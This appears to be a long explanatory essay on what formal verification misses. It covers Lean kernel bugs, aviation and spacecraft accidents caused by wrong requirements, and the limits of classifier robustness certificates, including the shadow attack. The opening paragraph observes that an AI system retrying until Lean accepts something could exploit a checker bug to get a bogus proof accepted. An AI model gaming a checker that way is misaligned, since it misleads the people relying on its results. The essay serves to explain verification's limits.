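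In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed another bogus proof that every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 displayed as checked. Someone writing an honest proof would rarely trigger a bug like these by accident, but an AI system that keeps trying until Lean accepts something could well find one. Lean's developers encourage others to write independent kernels, so users can check a proof with more than one.

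## How did flight software that met its requirements contribute to accidents?

Flight software has contributed to several accidents while meeting its requirements. This software was certified but not formally verified. The accidents are still relevant to verified systems because a proof would probably have used the same requirements as its specification, in which case the software would have passed verification just as it passed its tests.

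Most airliner software is certified under DO-178, an industry standard from the early 1980s. Under the current version, DO-178C, developers link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also measure how much of the code the tests exercise. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. (A supplement allows formal proofs in place of some tests.)

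The requirements come from a separate safety assessment. Engineers work out what each failure would do to the aircraft and classify the effect as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A major effect may occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in ten million, and a catastrophic one once in a billion. They should also check at this stage that the requirements are complete, but they do so mainly through review, analysis and simulation.

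### When was the aircraft on the ground at Warsaw?

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed in heavy rain at Warsaw, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

An airliner slows down after landing with wheel brakes, ground spoilers and thrust reversers. Ground spoilers are wing panels that rise to destroy lift, putting the aircraft's weight on its wheels so the brakes grip better. Thrust reversers direct engine thrust forwards. Deploying either in the air could be disastrous, so the A320's designers locked both until the aircraft was on the ground and gave pilots no way to override the lock. In 1991 a reverser deployed on a different airliner, a Lauda Air Boeing 767 climbing over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died.

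Like the computer in the zoo turnstile, the A320's computers could not observe the event they cared about. They had to infer it from the load on the main landing-gear struts and the speed of the wheels. Let F be the load on a strut in kilograms and v the wheel speed in knots, with L and R for left and right. Once the pilots had selected the devices, the conditions were:

Spoilers extend ⇔ (F_L ≥ 6,300 ∧ F_R ≥ 6,300) ∨ (v_L > 72 ∧ v_R > 72)

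Reversers deploy ⇔ F_L ≥ 6,300 ∧ F_R ≥ 6,300

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The flight recorder shows how the landing went:

| Time | Distance along runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right strut compresses |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 m | 164 knots | Nose wheel touches down |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Crew selects full reverse thrust |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left strut compresses |
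| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully extended |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reversers at full power |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | Aircraft leaves the runway |

The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in wind, and had added 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed (Airbus's allowed 15). The wind then shifted, and by touchdown it had become a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the aircraft's limit of 10. The pilot had lowered the right wing to counter a crosswind, so the right wheels touched first.

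At that speed, the wings were still carrying most of the aircraft's weight of about 58,900 kilograms. The spoilers would have put more weight on the two struts, but they could not extend until the struts were carrying at least 12,600 kilograms between them, about a fifth of the total. The wheel-speed condition was not met either, because it required the wheels on both sides to be turning fast, and the left wheels had little or no contact with the wet runway. Even after the left strut compressed, about four more seconds passed before the wheels were turning fast enough for the brakes to work.

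The designers relied on two environment assumptions. They assumed that if both struts carry a load, the aircraft is on the ground. That assumption prevents the devices from deploying in the air, and it held at Warsaw. They also assumed that an aircraft on the ground will have either both struts loaded or both sets of wheels turning fast. This was false for nine seconds, during which the aircraft covered 755 metres of runway. (NASA probably lost a Mars lander to the opposite error, when its software mistook a jolt during descent for touchdown.)

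Testing to today's standard might not have exposed the problem. To show that the left strut can decide the outcome by itself, a tester has to try a case with the right strut loaded, the left strut unloaded and the wheels turning slowly. Under the formula, the spoilers should stay down in that case, so the software would pass this required test even if it reproduced the Warsaw landing.

The investigators attributed the accident mainly to the crew, who could still have abandoned the landing, and listed the braking logic as a contributing factor. A rough calculation supports giving weight to both. Between the compression of the left strut and leaving the runway, the aircraft decelerated at an average of 1.9 m/s². Slowing at that rate from its first touchdown at 170 knots, it would have needed about 1,990 metres to stop, and 2,030 metres of runway remained. It might just have stopped in time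 if the braking devices had worked at once, but the crew had landed so fast and so far along the runway that there was almost no margin.

### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and on both flights, a false sensor reading repeatedly activated software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

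The sensor measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Certification rules require that the control column become harder to pull as the aircraft approaches a stall. The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward. At high angles of attack, they push the nose up and make the column feel lighter. Boeing designed MCAS to compensate by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

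Boeing at first wanted MCAS only for tight turns at high speed. It could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees, and only if both the angle of attack and the load factor (the g-force on the aircraft) were high. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. Tail surfaces have less effect in slow air, so the engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A slow approach to a stall does not produce an unusual load factor, so they removed that condition too:

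Original: flaps up ∧ manual flight ∧ high angle of attack ∧ high load factor

Revised: flaps up ∧ manual flight ∧ high angle of attack

In level flight, a false angle-of-attack reading would not have activated the original version of MCAS, because the load factor would have been normal. In the revised version, a false reading alone could activate the system. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.

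MCAS could also act repeatedly. It stopped when a pilot moved the stabiliser with the electric trim switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them if the angle-of-attack reading was still high. If the angle really was high, lowering the nose would bring the reading down and end the cycle. If the sensor was stuck at a high value, lowering the nose would not change the reading, so the cycle could continue indefinitely.

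On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who countered it less effectively. Another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the night before, but switched off the electric trim motor and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor too, but the aircraft was going too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

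As far as investigators found, MCAS did what Boeing had specified. The errors were in the requirements. They let one sensor activate a powerful control without checking it against the other sensor, and they set no limit on the total movement over repeated activations. A machine-checked proof that the code met those requirements would not have prevented either crash.

Boeing accepted them on the basis of its safety assessment. Its engineers classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", which did not require protection against the failure of a single sensor. They assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. They also reasoned that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would correct each one before the next. Their simulator tests moved the stabiliser but did not reproduce the other effects of a bad sensor, such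 as the false stall warning and conflicting airspeed and altitude readings that the crews faced in both accidents. A US House of Representatives committee later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

Oversight also failed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's staff. A panel of international regulators found that, after expanding MCAS, Boeing had not fully updated the documents it gave the FAA. Boeing also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had given the FAA group responsible for training misleading information about the system's wider range.

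The MAX's software also failed to meet one requirement outright. It was supposed to warn pilots when the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it did so only on aircraft with an optional indicator. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and postponed the fix. Indonesian investigators listed the missing warning as a contributing factor in the Lion Air crash. Ordinary verification could have caught this mistake, but it would not have changed MCAS.

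Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

### Two spikes, 1.2 seconds apart

Comparing sensors helps only if the software handles every way they might disagree. The Airbus A330 that flew as Qantas flight 72 on 7 October 2008 had three units supplying angle-of-attack data, which its computers compared. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), one unit began sending intermittent false values, or spikes, while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet. Two minutes later, the computers pitched the nose down.

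The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seatbelt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

The computers normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2. If either of them deviated significantly from the other two values, the computers ignored the current readings and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. Suppose the true angle is 2 degrees and sensor 1 briefly reads 50:

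1. The computers notice the deviation and keep using 2 degrees.
2. Sensor 1 returns to normal during the next 1.2 seconds.
3. The waiting period ends, and the computers go back to averaging the two sensors.
4. If sensor 1 spikes again at that moment, the average becomes (50 + 2) / 2, or 26 degrees.

The computers then push the nose down as if the aircraft were about to stall. Neither a single spike nor two spikes with different timing would have caused trouble.

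The ATSB calls this a design limitation. Airbus's peer reviews, safety assessment, tests and simulations of the flight control system in 1991 and 1992 did not expose it. The engineers' assumptions about how a sensor could fail were too narrow, and they had not fully considered the effects of frequent spikes from one unit. An engineer could instead treat a faulty sensor as Lowe treated his intruder, letting it send any value at any time and searching for a sequence that defeats the filter.

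The faulty unit had itself met Airbus's specifications for reliability and undetected failures. Its processor sometimes labeled the value of one measurement as another, so an altitude could be sent as an angle of attack. The unit marked the false air data as valid, and its built-in tests were not designed to detect this kind of fault. Investigators knew of only three such failures in 128 million hours of operation. They could not identify the trigger and had too little evidence to tell whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had hit a chip.

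Even after the accident, the aircraft was within its certification limits. The ATSB judged the outcome to be "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic", and it was the only known case in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. That is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, below the usual limit of 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous effect. A rate estimated from one event is unreliable, and the true rate could be above the limit. But the limit does allow for some accidents of this kind, which a proof that the software always behaves correctly would not. Airbus nevertheless redesigned the filter.

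### The A320 recall of 2025

A similar but much milder event led to a recall. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancun to Newark, pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's account, reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025). French investigators, in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, found that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds. They think it probably happened as control passed between two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which move surfaces on the tail and wings.

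Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025) reported that one type of elevator aileron computer (ELAC) was vulnerable "in case of exposure to solar flares" when running software version L104. Earlier software for the same hardware was not affected. In the worst case, Airbus warned, the computer could move the elevator far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to go back to version L103+ before the next flight. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* said half the world's A320-family fleet was grounded, and described L104 as an update meant to protect against loss of control.

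Nobody has publicly explained how the new software made the computer more vulnerable. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, suggested that L104 might take some action in a state that corrupted data could falsely indicate, but said he was still puzzled. Another engineer in the same source pointed out that regulators have long required protection against radiation that flips bits in memory, for example by storing three copies of critical data. He guessed that the developers had added a function without protecting the data it used.

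Even if that guess is right, the requirements for the new function may have omitted the protection, or they may have included it and the programmers and testers missed it. The case would belong with Warsaw, MCAS and Qantas 72 only if the requirements omitted it. The link to the JetBlue flight is also unconfirmed. In *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, the European regulator EASA still described the ELAC malfunction as only a "possible contributing factor".

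## How did wrong assumptions and interfaces destroy spacecraft?

A rocket or lander may not meet its real environment until the mission itself, so its developers have to rely on written descriptions of that environment and on simulations built from them. Ariane 5 flight 501, Mars Climate Orbiter, Mars Polar Lander and Hakuto-R Mission 1 all went through tests, reviews or simulations, and the published accounts mention no formal proof for any of them. On three of the missions, the software broadly did what its written requirements or design called for. On the fourth, Mars Climate Orbiter, one program violated a correct interface specification, and nobody ran a test that would have shown the error.

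### Ariane 5 and the number that did not fit

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded less than 40 seconds after its main engine ignited. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to a calculation the rocket did not need.

Ariane 5 navigated with two inertial reference units, each a box of gyroscopes and accelerometers with its own computer. The two had identical hardware and software, with one active and the other ready to take over. The main computer used their data to swivel the engine nozzles. The units were almost the same as those on the older Ariane 4.

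Before launch, each unit has to work out which way is down and which way is north. This alignment makes sense only while the rocket is standing still. On Ariane 4, the unit entered flight mode nine seconds before launch, and the engineers let the alignment run for 50 seconds after that. If someone stopped the countdown in the last few seconds, the team could restart it without waiting at least 45 minutes for a new alignment. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets would share software. On Ariane 5, the alignment ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off.

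One of its results, the horizontal bias, depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software calculated it as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 2¹⁵ − 1, or 32,767. On flight 501 the number was too big, and the conversion raised an exception, an error signal that interrupts the program. The rest took less than three seconds:

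1. The backup unit's computer shut down 36.7 seconds after main engine ignition.
2. The active unit failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds later and sent out a diagnostic pattern.
3. The main computer treated the pattern as flight data and swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.
4. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the oncoming air, the boosters came off, and the self-destruct system fired.

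Engineers had left this conversion unprotected on purpose, to keep the unit's computer below 80% of its capacity. They examined every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables whose conversions were at risk. They protected four and left the other three, reasoning that those values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

For Ariane 4 that conclusion was right, because its path during the first 40 seconds kept the horizontal bias well below the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. If the bias grew in proportion to velocity and peaked at 10,000 on an Ariane 4 flight, it would reach 50,000 on Ariane 5. (Those two values are only an illustration.)

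The engineers' analysis amounted to an informal proof that no conversion would overflow, and it relied on an assumption about the rocket's path. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the three variables against trajectory data, even for Ariane 4. The source code did not explain the decision, so a reviewer on the Ariane 5 project had little chance of noticing it.

The supplier tested the units rigorously, in some respects beyond the conditions expected on Ariane 5, but never with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. Simulations of the whole flight used software models of the units. The project had originally planned to include the real units but dropped them in 1992, partly because it considered them already qualified and partly because artificial test signals would have been less precise.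 After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

The Board attributed the loss to "specification and design errors" in the unit's software, but its findings also support blaming reuse or testing. The specification required the processor to stop after any exception. That makes sense for a random hardware fault, because the backup unit will probably be healthy, but it is useless for a software fault that both units share. Nobody had stated the limits within which the reused software worked, and the Board thought such a statement should be mandatory. A ground test with simulated flight signals would also have exposed the problem.

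In *An analysis of the Ariane 5 flight 501 failure* (1997), Gérard Le Lann argues that the project failed to capture the requirements of the launcher and its environment, and sized the on-board computing system wrongly. He attributes the failure to these mistakes rather than to software errors.

Blaming the testers seems the least convincing explanation. They followed a specification that omitted the trajectory, and including it would have given them a reason to test the software on that trajectory. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the environment assumptions W changed when the software moved to a new rocket, and nobody checked whether the specification S and W still implied the requirements R.

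### Pounds and newtons on the way to Mars

NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter reached Mars on 23 September 1999. It disappeared behind the planet 49 seconds earlier than predicted, and its signal never returned. The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board (1999) found that two pieces of ground software used different units.

Lockheed Martin Astronautics operated the spacecraft, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) navigated it. The orbiter controlled its orientation with flywheels, which gradually gained momentum because sunlight pushed on its solar panels. It fired thrusters from time to time to remove that momentum, and each firing also changed its course slightly. Ground software calculated the impulse of each firing, which is force multiplied by time, and wrote it to a file for the navigators.

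The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-force seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software, which read the values as newton-seconds, underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45.

Each error was small, but the firings happened 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The orbiter's solar panels were asymmetrical, so sunlight twisted it more than it had twisted an earlier spacecraft. Engineers had planned to cancel the effect by flipping the orbiter every day, but they dropped the plan without telling the navigators.

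Proving the navigation software correct would not have helped, because the proof would have assumed that the file was in newton-seconds. Checking the program that produced the file against the interface specification would have found the mistake. The Board found that that program's developers had not used the specification properly in testing, and that apparently nobody had tested the ground software from end to end. The Board could not establish whether anyone had independently verified the software.

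The navigators had several chances to notice the error. For the first four months they could not use the files because of formatting errors, so they worked from emails with the times of the thruster firings. They began using the files in April 1999, and within a week something was clearly wrong with the data. But they could measure the orbiter's speed only along the line to Earth, by the Doppler shift of its radio signal, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. The spacecraft also calculated the velocity changes in the correct units and sent them to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch.

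They discussed the discrepancies by email instead of filing a formal anomaly report, which someone would have had to resolve. Meanwhile, calculations from Doppler data alone repeatedly placed the orbiter closer to Mars than the other methods did.

| Estimate | Closest approach to Mars |
|---|---|
| Target of the last course correction, on 15 September | 226 km |
| Navigators' estimates over the following week | 150–170 km |
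| Lowest estimate about an hour before arrival | 110 km |
| Lowest altitude considered survivable | 80 km |
| Reconstruction after the loss, with the correct units | 57 km |

The team discussed an extra manoeuvre to raise the Mars Climate Orbiter's path but had not prepared the procedures for it. They discovered the unit mix-up six days after the loss. SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* quotes Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, as saying that "the problem here was not the error" but the failure of NASA's checks to detect it.

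### A touchdown signal 1,500 metres up

Ten weeks later, NASA lost Mars Polar Lander. The lander was not designed to transmit data during its descent, so nobody can be certain what happened. But the JPL Special Review Board had little doubt that the descent engines had shut down too early (*Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 Missions*, 2000).

Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, and this movement could trigger a sensor for a few hundredths of a second.

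The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would therefore always count, and one under 10 milliseconds never would. In simplified form, the logic for each leg was:

```
every 10 milliseconds:
    if the last two readings are both positive:
        touchdown = true
    if touchdown and sensor_good and radar_has_detected_40_m:
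        stop the engines
```

When the radar detected an altitude of 40 metres, the software checked whether each sensor was stuck in the "on" position. The false signal had ended about a minute earlier, so the sensor passed. But nothing had set `touchdown` back to false, and the engines stopped at once. The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second. Falling 40 metres in Martian gravity would have increased its speed to

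√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

which is nearly nine times the planned landing speed of 2.5. For the next lander, engineers fixed the fault with one line that reset `touchdown` to false before each check.

The system requirements were meant to prevent this. Under them, the software had to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, so that the load on the processor would stay constant. It also had to ignore the readings until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure later changed to 40. When someone turned these into more detailed software requirements, they left out the rule about ignoring the readings.

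The software requirements still called for two consecutive positive readings from a working sensor, but did not specify when those readings had to occur, so readings from 1,500 metres up counted. Testers based their test cases on the same requirements, so they also left out the test that might have caught the fault.

The original instruction was itself incomplete because it did not mention the false signals it was meant to guard against. A programmer could have read it as requiring only that the engines not stop above 40 metres, which the software already ensured.

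The lander's software had been through a serious review process. Engineers held walkthroughs of the requirements, design, code and test plans, then tested the software in parts, as a whole and on the lander. The JPL Special Review Board identified several near misses:

- A leg test on 16 June 1997 produced the false signal. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors.
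- In June 1998, engineers unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors had faulty wiring. They corrected the wiring and pushed up on the feet to check it, but did not unfold the legs again.
- Testers simulated a sensor that was permanently on. The software correctly ignored it, which gave them some confidence in the design.
- After the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, more than 50 senior experts at JPL listed ways in which the landing could fail. They included a premature touchdown signal, but Lockheed Martin's description of the software satisfied them.

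The fault was discovered by accident after the loss, when an engineer testing the next lander pressed the simulated-touchdown button too early, released it, and was surprised to see the engines shut down.

Engineers then unfolded that lander's legs twice in a cold vacuum chamber. Each time, at least one leg gave a false signal long enough to stop the engines. These results make the explanation very likely, although the Board could not rule out others, such as a landing site too rough for the lander.

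### A crater rim mistaken for a broken sensor

While Mars Polar Lander's software accepted a false signal, the software on Hakuto-R Mission 1, a Moon lander built by the Japanese company ispace, rejected a true one in April 2023. According to ispace, the lander estimated its altitude as zero when it was still about 5 kilometres up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell.

The lander kept a running estimate of its altitude and compared it with measurements from a laser rangefinder. As the lander passed over the rim of Atlas crater, the ground below dropped by about 3 kilometres, so the measured altitude rose by the same amount. The measurement was correct, as Mehta notes in *Moon Monday #129*, but a software filter meant to protect the lander against faulty hardware classified the jump as a sensor fault. Digital Trends quotes ispace as saying that the software then shut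 out the rangefinder's altitude data. The rim accounts for about 3 kilometres of the 5-kilometre error, and the rest presumably built up while the lander was relying on its own estimate.

The filter's designers had assumed that a large, sudden disagreement meant a broken sensor. That is reasonable over fairly level ground but false on a route that crosses a 3-kilometre cliff. The assumption's validity therefore depended on the landing site, which ispace had changed. TechPlugged's *ispace* reports that the change came after the critical design review, the formal examination of the finished design, and that the landing simulations did not account for the terrain along the route. According to *Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused by a crater*, the company said it had not considered the terrain enough, partly because of the change.

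This explanation comes from ispace's own analysis of its flight data, so the evidence is more limited than for the Ariane and Mars losses, which inquiry boards reported on in detail. But the mechanism is simple, and the altitude error explains why the lander ran out of fuel.

### Were these losses typical?

Four well-known accidents can't show how common such errors are. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical, embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined errors that engineers caught during integration and system testing of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Of these, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo could have had significant or catastrophic effects. They most often arose because the written requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed, or because developers misunderstood how the software interacted with the rest of the system.

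An article published by NASA (2013) reports that its author's team examined 130 root causes of software problems and traced most of them to a poor understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, not to coding errors.

Lutz's sample probably overstates the share of requirements errors among all programming mistakes, because developers had already reviewed and tested the individual parts of the software. Those checks remove many coding errors but few misunderstandings about what the software should do. The errors that survive them are still the relevant ones for deciding whether a spacecraft is ready to fly.

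Testing records also provide information missing from the accident reports. Leveson, who studied the role of software in spacecraft accidents, found several official reports in which investigators implicated the software but never examined how it had been developed.

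## What does a robustness certificate for a classifier leave out?

Nobody can prove that an image classifier labels all cats correctly, because nobody has a formula that picks out every photograph of a cat. The difficulty is even greater for general AI systems. Researchers instead prove something narrower, that the label stays the same when an image changes slightly. A robustness certificate is a proof of this kind, and it covers every input within a stated distance of a given input.

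Researchers want robustness certificates because of adversarial examples. Someone who knows a neural network's weights can usually make it mislabel an image by changing the image too slightly for people to notice. Many defences seemed to work until somebody tried a stronger attack. A certificate proves that no attack, however strong, can change the label while staying within a stated distance of the original image.

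An image is a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, which run from 0 to 1 here. If δ is the list of changes to those numbers, researchers mostly measure its size in one of these ways:

- ℓ1: the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs
- ℓ2: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), the ordinary straight-line distance
- ℓ∞: the largest single change

Changing 100 of an image's pixel values by 0.1 each gives an ℓ1 distance of 10, an ℓ2 distance of 1 and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1. All three are proxies for how different two images look to a person.

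### Smoothing a classifier with noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a paper proof of a certificate that works for any classifier, however large. They call the original network the base classifier and build a "smoothed" one from it:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy.
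2. Run the base classifier on all the copies. The most common label is the smoothed classifier's answer.
3. From the counts, work out a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets that label.
4. If p is more than a half, certify the ℓ2 radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is about 1.16.

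To see where the formula comes from, suppose an attacker moves the image by a distance d. The base classifier that would suffer most from this has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's direction, with the original label on one side and another label on the other. Since 99% of the noisy copies fall on the original side, the boundary is 2.33σ away. After the move, the share still on that side is

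Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. With σ = 0.5, a move of 1 leaves 63% of the copies with the original label, so the answer stands. A move of 1.2 leaves 47%, and the answer may change. Any other base classifier with the same p does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

Nobody can calculate the probability p exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and the user sets that chance in advance.

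### A slightly brighter picture

Many ImageNet classifiers take an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours, or 150,528 numbers. Brightening all of them by 0.01 is hardly noticeable, but the ℓ2 distance is

√150,528 × 0.01 ≈ 3.88

which is more than three times the certified radius of 1.16. Brightening every number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, already moves the image by 1.52. On the other hand, the certificate does cover setting one black pixel's red value to full, which moves the image by exactly 1 and may leave a visible dot.

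More noise would give a larger radius but make the classifier less accurate. Suppose all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label and the user accepts a 0.1% risk of error. Then p is 0.001^(1/10,000), or about 0.9993, and R is 3.2σ, so σ would have to be above 1.2 for R to reach 3.88. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier with σ = 1.0 labelled only 44% of images correctly, because so much noise also hides the content of the picture.

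Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that get both the right label and a certificate of a given radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.

Smoothing is still one of the leading methods for ℓ2 distances, where *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks it at the top alongside Lipschitz networks. A Lipschitz network limits how fast its scores can change as the image changes. If no score can change by more than the distance the image moves, and the top score leads the next by 3, an attacker has to move the image by at least 1.5 to change the label. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to models with a billion parameters. It also criticises smoothing for needing thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, and for certifying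 some adversarial examples by chance. The rate is usually below 0.1%, but *LipNeXt* describes even that as unacceptable where security is critical.

The highest recent figures come from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which reports 84.3% certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The best earlier method in its comparison reached 69.8%. At a radius of 3, the figures are 76.1% and 29.2%. These numbers need some caution because the method replaces the network near each image with a linear approximation, and anyone relying on the certificates would want a proof that they hold for the network itself. The figures can't be compared with the 2019 ImageNet results because the images, classes and distance measure all differ.

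### Strong certificates for wrong labels

A classifier that labels every image a cat would receive a certificate of unlimited radius for each one, so robustness alone is a poor specification by Gerhart and Yelowitz's absurd program test. Certified accuracy addresses this by also requiring the label to be correct, but it can only be measured on test images whose correct labels are already known. For a new image, the user has only the classifier's label and the radius, which don't show whether the label is correct.

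If the radius is 0.5, the user knows that nobody made this image by altering one with a different label by less than 0.5, but somebody may have altered one by 5. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) warns that a certificate cannot show whether an attacker has already tampered with the image.

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) exploited this on handwritten digits. The attack generated new images from scratch instead of altering existing ones, and kept those that a certified classifier got wrong. People then judged which digit each image showed. The stronger of the two defences could certify 94.2% of the ordinary test images against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. That limit doesn't apply to a digit generated from scratch, because there is no original image to measure changes from.

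Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, went further and attacked the certificate along with the label. A careless adversarial image often lies close to the boundary between two labels, where it gets a small radius or none, and a user could treat that as a warning. Their "shadow attack" looks for an image deep inside the territory of the wrong label. It starts with a real image and searches for a change δ that makes a chosen wrong label as likely as possible, averaged over 400 noisy copies. There is no limit on the distance. Penalties keep the change natural-looking:

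- one for shifting the average level of any colour
- one for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels
- one for changing red, green and blue by different amounts

What remains looks like soft shadows and highlights. In one case, a picture of a black swan got a strong certificate as a hook.

On images where the smoothed classifier gave an answer at all, the attack always succeeded. A stricter version, which changed all three colours equally, succeeded 98.5% of the time. Ghiasi and colleagues write that the false certificates were on average larger than those for natural images, but their own measurements support this only in part:

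| Images | σ | Mean radius, natural image | Mean radius, shadow attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

With more noise on ImageNet, the false certificates were clearly weaker. The researchers may have limited the attack there by trying only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels to save time. Even so, a mean radius of 0.64 for a wrong label would reassure most users.

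They also attacked CROWN-IBP, a method that certifies ℓ∞ distances without sampling. It goes through the network layer by layer and calculates the range that each value could take if every pixel changed by up to ε. With ε = 8/255, about 33% of the attack images got a wrong label with a certificate, while only 28–29% of natural images got the right label with one. With ε = 2/255, the attack succeeded 46–50% of the time, going by the paper's table. (The text says roughly 15%, which doesn't match.)

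None of this contradicts a theorem, and Ghiasi and colleagues call the certificates "technically correct". But it would be a mistake to treat a large radius as evidence that the label is right.

### Certificates for brightness and rotation

One reply is to certify the changes that people overlook. Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so one can apply it to a single number, the brightness b, instead of to 150,528 numbers. If the brightness of the whole image is shifted at random with a standard deviation of 0.1, and at least 99% of the shifted copies get the same label, the smoothed answer holds for every uniform shift of up to 0.23, far more than the 0.01 in the example.

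This argument works only if two shifts in a row equal one larger shift. That is true of brightness until some pixel values reach their limits of 0 or 1. It is only roughly true of rotation, because software has to estimate new pixel values each time it turns an image, so turning it by 10 degrees and then 20 gives a slightly different picture from turning it by 30. Researchers have produced certificates for rotations and several other transformations, but they have to bound this error first.

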